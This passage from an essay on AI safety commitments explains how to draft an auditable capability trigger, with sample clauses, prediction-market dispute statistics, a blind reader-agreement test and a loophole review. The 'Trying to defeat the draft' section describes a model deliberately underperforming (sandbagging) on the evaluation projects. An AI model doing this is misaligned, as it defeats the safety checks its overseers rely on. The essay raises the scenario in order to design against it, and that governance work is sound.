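The drawback of this threshold is false alarms. A model that can complete only 30 percent of such projects still has roughly a 30 percent chance of reaching 14. A larger test set would produce fewer false alarms, but each extra project adds about 160 hours of human work.

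Clause 4 stops the company from passing the test by not trying. METR's template describes the required effort as the kind a malicious actor with the full weights might make, including further training and teams of AI agents. People can still argue about whether the testers tried hard enough.

The draft is now about 160 words long, and it no longer matches the promise the company would like to announce. Metaculus' *Question Approval Checklist* warns against a headline that makes a stronger or weaker claim than the detailed criteria, so the company's summary should mention month-long research projects with a set brief rather than "the work of a junior AI researcher".

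### Source, resolver, deadline and amendments

A trigger also needs to name the source that will resolve it. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (2026), which tests AI forecasters as traders, excludes a market on AI rankings because several plausible leaderboards could show different rankings on the same day. The market's operator would then have decided the result by choosing a leaderboard.

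A statement by the company would be a poor source. Metaculus discourages questions that depend on someone saying particular words, such as when a losing candidate will concede, because people under pressure choose vaguer ones. The draft relies on a published count instead. It adds these clauses:

> 6. Annex A names an assessor, a reserve assessor and a security auditor. The assessor tests each model on Project Set 1 and publishes the count. Nobody may use a model before its first count, except for safety testing. The assessor repeats the test every six months, and whenever we quadruple the model's training computation.
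> 7. If the assessor replaces the set, the new one must also have 40 projects that satisfy clause 3. If the assessor stops work, the reserve takes over. If a count is more than 60 days late, the model meets the trigger until the count appears.
> 8. Either party may dispute a count before a panel of three people the parties chose before signing. The panel decides within ten days, and until then the model counts as meeting the trigger. The security auditor decides when the weights have the protection in clause 5.
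> 9. We will carry out clause 5 within 72 hours after a model meets the trigger.
> 10. A change to this text, or a note on its meaning, takes effect 90 days after we publish it and does not apply to models already in training. A change that only makes the text stricter takes effect at once.

Clause 7 sets a default because annulling a safety trigger would release the developer from the commitment. When Metaculus can't settle a forecasting question, it scores nobody, which is fair to forecasters. It resolves the question as "ambiguous" if nobody can establish what happened, and annuls it if the facts are clear but the question is not.

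The testing schedule in clause 6 follows METR's template, which calls for repeating the full evaluation every six months or after a fourfold increase in effective computing power. That is much looser than retesting after a 5 percent increase, but a test this long can't be run every few weeks. The amendment rule is stricter than METR's. Under METR's rule, a committee approves a change two weeks before it is adopted, and the company publishes the change only on adoption.

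The text is now about 360 words long, but its dependence on outside bodies matters more than its length. The company has to give an assessor and an auditor deep access, and somebody has to pay them without making them beholden to the company.

### How often published questions fail

A drafter might read the ten clauses, find them clear and stop there. The record of forecasting sites is a reason not to.

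*What Prediction-Market Contracts Reveal at Launch* (Mahrous, 2026) studied 529,408 Polymarket markets whose dispute history was available. Traders had formally challenged the resolution of 1,634 of them, or 0.31 percent. The rate is probably low partly because nearly three-quarters of the markets in the wider sample concerned crypto, finance or sport, where a source usually reports a number or a score. The rate was 0.08 percent for markets that used an automated price feed, 1.01 percent for those with no identifiable source, and 1.64 percent for those on whether a public figure or news outlet would mention a certain word. Disputed markets had 8.6 percent of the trading volume, so disputes are much more common where more money is at stake.

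Other counts are higher, partly because they measure different things. *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I* (Nechepurenko, 2026) found 1,604 disputes among 159,447 proposed answers on Polymarket up to November 2025, or about 1 percent. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) reports that Metaculus has annulled about 8 percent of its questions. A commitment about AI research is more like a typical Metaculus question than a bet on the price of bitcoin, so a drafter should probably expect a rate closer to 8 percent.

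Many of the failures have little to do with disputed meanings. *The Oracle Is Not Enough* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) classified 3,323 votes by UMA's token holders and found that 54 percent ended in the answer "too early", because somebody had proposed a result before the rules allowed one. Bosse and colleagues had an expert resolve 100 questions written by language models, and the expert annulled three for lack of data. A US government shutdown had interrupted the source for one, and the other two relied on sources that didn't publish the required figure. A drafter can catch this last problem by running the whole procedure on an existing model before signing.

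Mahrous also compared each disputed market with up to four undisputed ones on the same topic, from the same quarter and with the same type of source. Each extra school grade of reading difficulty was associated with 23 percent higher odds of a dispute. Markets with any clause on edge cases had 3.8 times the odds of those with none, but among markets that had such clauses, fuller coverage was associated with lower odds. Mahrous attributes the higher odds to people adding these clauses when they expect trouble. The comparison is a good reason to prefer plain sentences, though it can't prove that they prevent disputes.

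Reading a rule is a poor way to find out whether people will dispute it. Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, showed four language models the rules of 549 disputed markets and 549 undisputed ones. The best model told them apart with 57 percent accuracy, compared with 50 percent for guessing. People who write questions miss problems too. Nechepurenko counted 1,549 official clarifications on Polymarket, most of them issued after an answer had been requested but before anyone had proposed one. In the study by Bosse and colleagues, outside forecasters rejected 12 of 149 questions as ambiguous or otherwise flawed, even though an automated checker had given every question its top rating for clarity.

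### A blind test with two readers

A better check is to have people apply the draft. Two readers who took no part in writing it receive the same 20 short scenarios. Working separately, each marks every scenario "met" or "not met" and cites the deciding clause. The scenarios state all the relevant facts, so disagreements should come from the draft's wording. Ideally, one reader has worked for an AI company and the other for one of its critics.

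The scenarios should be borderline, and about half should look like cases where the model meets the trigger. One scenario might describe a model that completes 13 projects and refuses another. Bosse and colleagues report that resolving a question by hand takes 13 minutes on average. At that rate, two readers would need less than nine hours in total.

Suppose these are the results:

| | Reader B: met | Reader B: not met | Total |
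|---|---|---|---|
| Reader A: met | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Reader A: not met | 1 | 9 | 10 |
| Total | 9 | 11 | 20 |

The readers agree on 17 scenarios, so observed agreement is 17/20, or 0.85. But two people who answered at random would also agree quite often. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement between two raters, corrects for this. Reader A says "met" 10 times out of 20 and Reader B 9 times, so by chance both would say "met" with probability 0.50 × 0.45 = 0.225. Both would say "not met" with probability 0.50 × 0.55 = 0.275. Chance agreement is the sum, 0.50, and

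κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.85 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.70

The readers therefore achieved 70 percent of the possible improvement over chance. The correction for chance matters most when most scenarios get the same answer. If Reader A had said "met" only twice and Reader B three times, they could still have agreed on 17 scenarios, but chance agreement would have been 0.78 and kappa only about 0.32. A drafter could get a high raw score by filling the test with easy cases.

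Researchers would often call a kappa of 0.70 good. For a trigger it is a warning, because the readers disagreed on three of 20 cases with nothing at stake. The figure is also imprecise, with a 95 percent interval from roughly 0.4 to 1. The three disagreements are more useful than the number:

| Scenario | Reader A | Reader B |
|---|---|---|
| The model completes 14 projects, but during one of them a tester restarts a frozen computer | Met | Not met, because the restart was human help |
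| The model completes 12 projects alone, and 16 when 50 copies of it divide up the work | Met | Not met, because 50 copies make 50 attempts |
| The model completes 13 projects, then the assessor corrects a faulty pass mark and a fourteenth result would pass | Not met, because clause 3 fixes the pass marks in advance | Met |

Both readers have a reasonable case each time. The repair adds three sentences to clauses 2 and 3:

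> Testers may restart equipment and restore access to files, and this does not count as help. An attempt may use any number of copies of the model, but must end in a single result. If a pass mark proves wrong, the assessor replaces the project and the model attempts the new one.

The second sentence makes the trigger easier to meet, so the company might want a higher count in return. It is better to have that negotiation before any model has a score.

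The next round needs new readers and new scenarios, since the first two readers now know where the problems were. Even if the new pair agreed on all 20 scenarios, the true rate of disagreement on such cases could still be as high as about 14 percent.

### Language models as readers

Language models can read hundreds of scenarios cheaply and resolve questions fairly well. Wen and colleagues gave models 259 disputed Polymarket markets and told them to use only information from before the vote. The best model matched UMA's final answer 89.6 percent of the time, but UMA's answer can itself be wrong, as its vote on the Ukraine minerals deal shows.

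Bosse and colleagues compared their automated resolver's answers with the expert's and found four errors in 100. In two of these, the resolver answered a question that the expert had annulled. Three copies of Gemini 3 Pro, which did most of the resolver's work, would have annulled none of the 1,499 questions in the full set. A drafter who uses models to test a clause should therefore offer "the text does not settle this" as an answer, but shouldn't assume the clause is clear because the models rarely choose it.

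The models should answer separately, without debating first. Kota (2026), in *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, had three models resolve 1,189 questions from Kalshi. Separate votes, weighted by confidence, were right 83.4 percent of the time, but accuracy fell to about 76 percent when the models debated first, because some switched from correct answers when others disagreed confidently. The models also tended to make the same mistakes, so using three of them protects against error less than using three independent readers would.

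But all three gave the same answer with high confidence on 47 percent of the questions, and those answers were right 97.9 percent of the time. Kota suggests accepting those answers and sending the rest to people. That would also work for testing a draft. All three studies used models from 2025 or earlier, so current ones probably make fewer errors. A developer should still avoid using the model that the commitment covers.

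### Trying to defeat the draft

Honest readers can agree on how a trigger resolves and still miss what a company could do if it wanted to avoid it. *Best practices for question writing*, a guide for forecasters, lists "spurious resolutions" and "trivial pathways" as failures. Both are worth looking for deliberately, preferably by paying someone for each example they find.

One easy way round the draft is to buy. Clause 1 covers models that the company trains, so its staff could do their research with a model from another developer, or from a subsidiary. The repair is to widen the clause:

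> This commitment covers every model we train, and every other model we use for AI research. "We" includes any company we control.

The company now depends on other developers to let the assessor test their models, and it may have to give up a useful tool if they refuse.

A harder problem is a model that fails on purpose. The company could record the 40 projects during the first test and train later versions to do badly on them, or a model might recognise the test and sandbag on its own, which testers may not be able to detect. A fresh set of projects for each test would stop the first trick but not the second, and would cost another 6,400 hours each time. Evidence from ordinary work is harder to fake, because a company that makes its model useless at research loses the benefit of having it:

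> 11. A model also meets the trigger if, in ordinary use over any six months, it completes at least 14 projects that the assessor estimates would take the person in clause 3 at least 120 hours each, and the completed projects are at least 35 percent of all such projects it began. We will give the assessor all records of the model's research work.

The 35 percent requirement matches 14 out of 40. Without it, a weak model could meet the trigger with 14 lucky successes in a thousand attempts. But the word "estimates" brings back some judgement. Staff could also divide a 150-hour project into three parts to keep each below the limit. The assessor would have to count related parts as one project, and people would sometimes disagree about which parts belong together.

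The last attack uses a hypothetical model that is bad at month-long projects but runs thousands of small experiments a day, and so speeds up AI research more than a team of junior researchers could. It might complete only five of the 40 projects and never begin anything that would take a person 120 hours, so no clause would cover it. The drafter could add a rule about small experiments, but the next unforeseen case would be different.

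### A backstop in general terms

*Systematizing epistemics*, a LessWrong post on resolving forecasts, recommends choosing openly how much to settle in advance and how much to leave to general principles. The draft has taken detailed rules as far as it reasonably can, so its last clause states a principle and leaves the panel to apply it:

> 12. A model also meets the trigger if the panel decides unanimously that the model contributes at least as much to AI research as one that barely meets clause 2. Either party may ask for this decision, and the panel must publish its reasons. The panel may not use this clause to find that a model does not meet the trigger.

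Metaculus does something similar for questions that it thinks could be in the top 1 percent by impact. It appoints a Resolution Council, a named person or group whose decision settles the question.

The clause reintroduces the dispute that the rest of the draft was meant to avoid. "At least as much" has no unit. To apply it, the panel has to judge how fast research would have gone without the model. The same kind of comparison made Anthropic's threshold for doubled progress so hard to settle. The company would say that thousands of small experiments are activity but not progress, a critic would say they are progress, and no count would show who was right. Even if a model has completed none of the 40 projects, the company can't be sure in advance that it hasn't met the trigger.

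This dispute stays fairly small because the panel can only add cases and must be unanimous. Unanimity protects the company from one alarmed member but lets one lenient member block a justified finding. A majority rule would reverse that trade-off. If the panel has to use the backstop twice for the same kind of model, the parties should write a specific rule for that kind.

### Checklist

| Failure pattern | Repair |
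|---|---|
| A word has two meanings | Replace it with an event that someone could observe, and say which borderline events count |
| A word of degree has no cutoff | Set a number, with its unit and how to count it |
| The headline and the details differ | Make the summary claim no more than the criteria, and state which text prevails |
| The baseline moves, or nobody can rebuild it | Measure it before signing and write the result into the text |
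| A version, setting or bought-in model escapes | Include everything by default, with exceptions only if published before the test |
| The test misses the capability of concern | Add a second route based on ordinary use |
| The score is too close to call | State the pass count, the number of attempts and who bears the doubt |
| The source changes, ends or reports late | Fix the edition, name a reserve and set a default that doesn't reward delay |
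| The company judges its own model | Let someone else dispute the answer before a panel chosen in advance |
| Nobody knows when to act | Give deadlines in hours or days, counted from a recorded event |
| The company changes the text when it becomes inconvenient | Require notice, and keep the old text for models already in training |
| Careful readers disagree | Test blind on borderline scenarios, repair the text, and test again with new readers |
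| Something happens that no clause covers | Add a general clause that can only bring more cases in |
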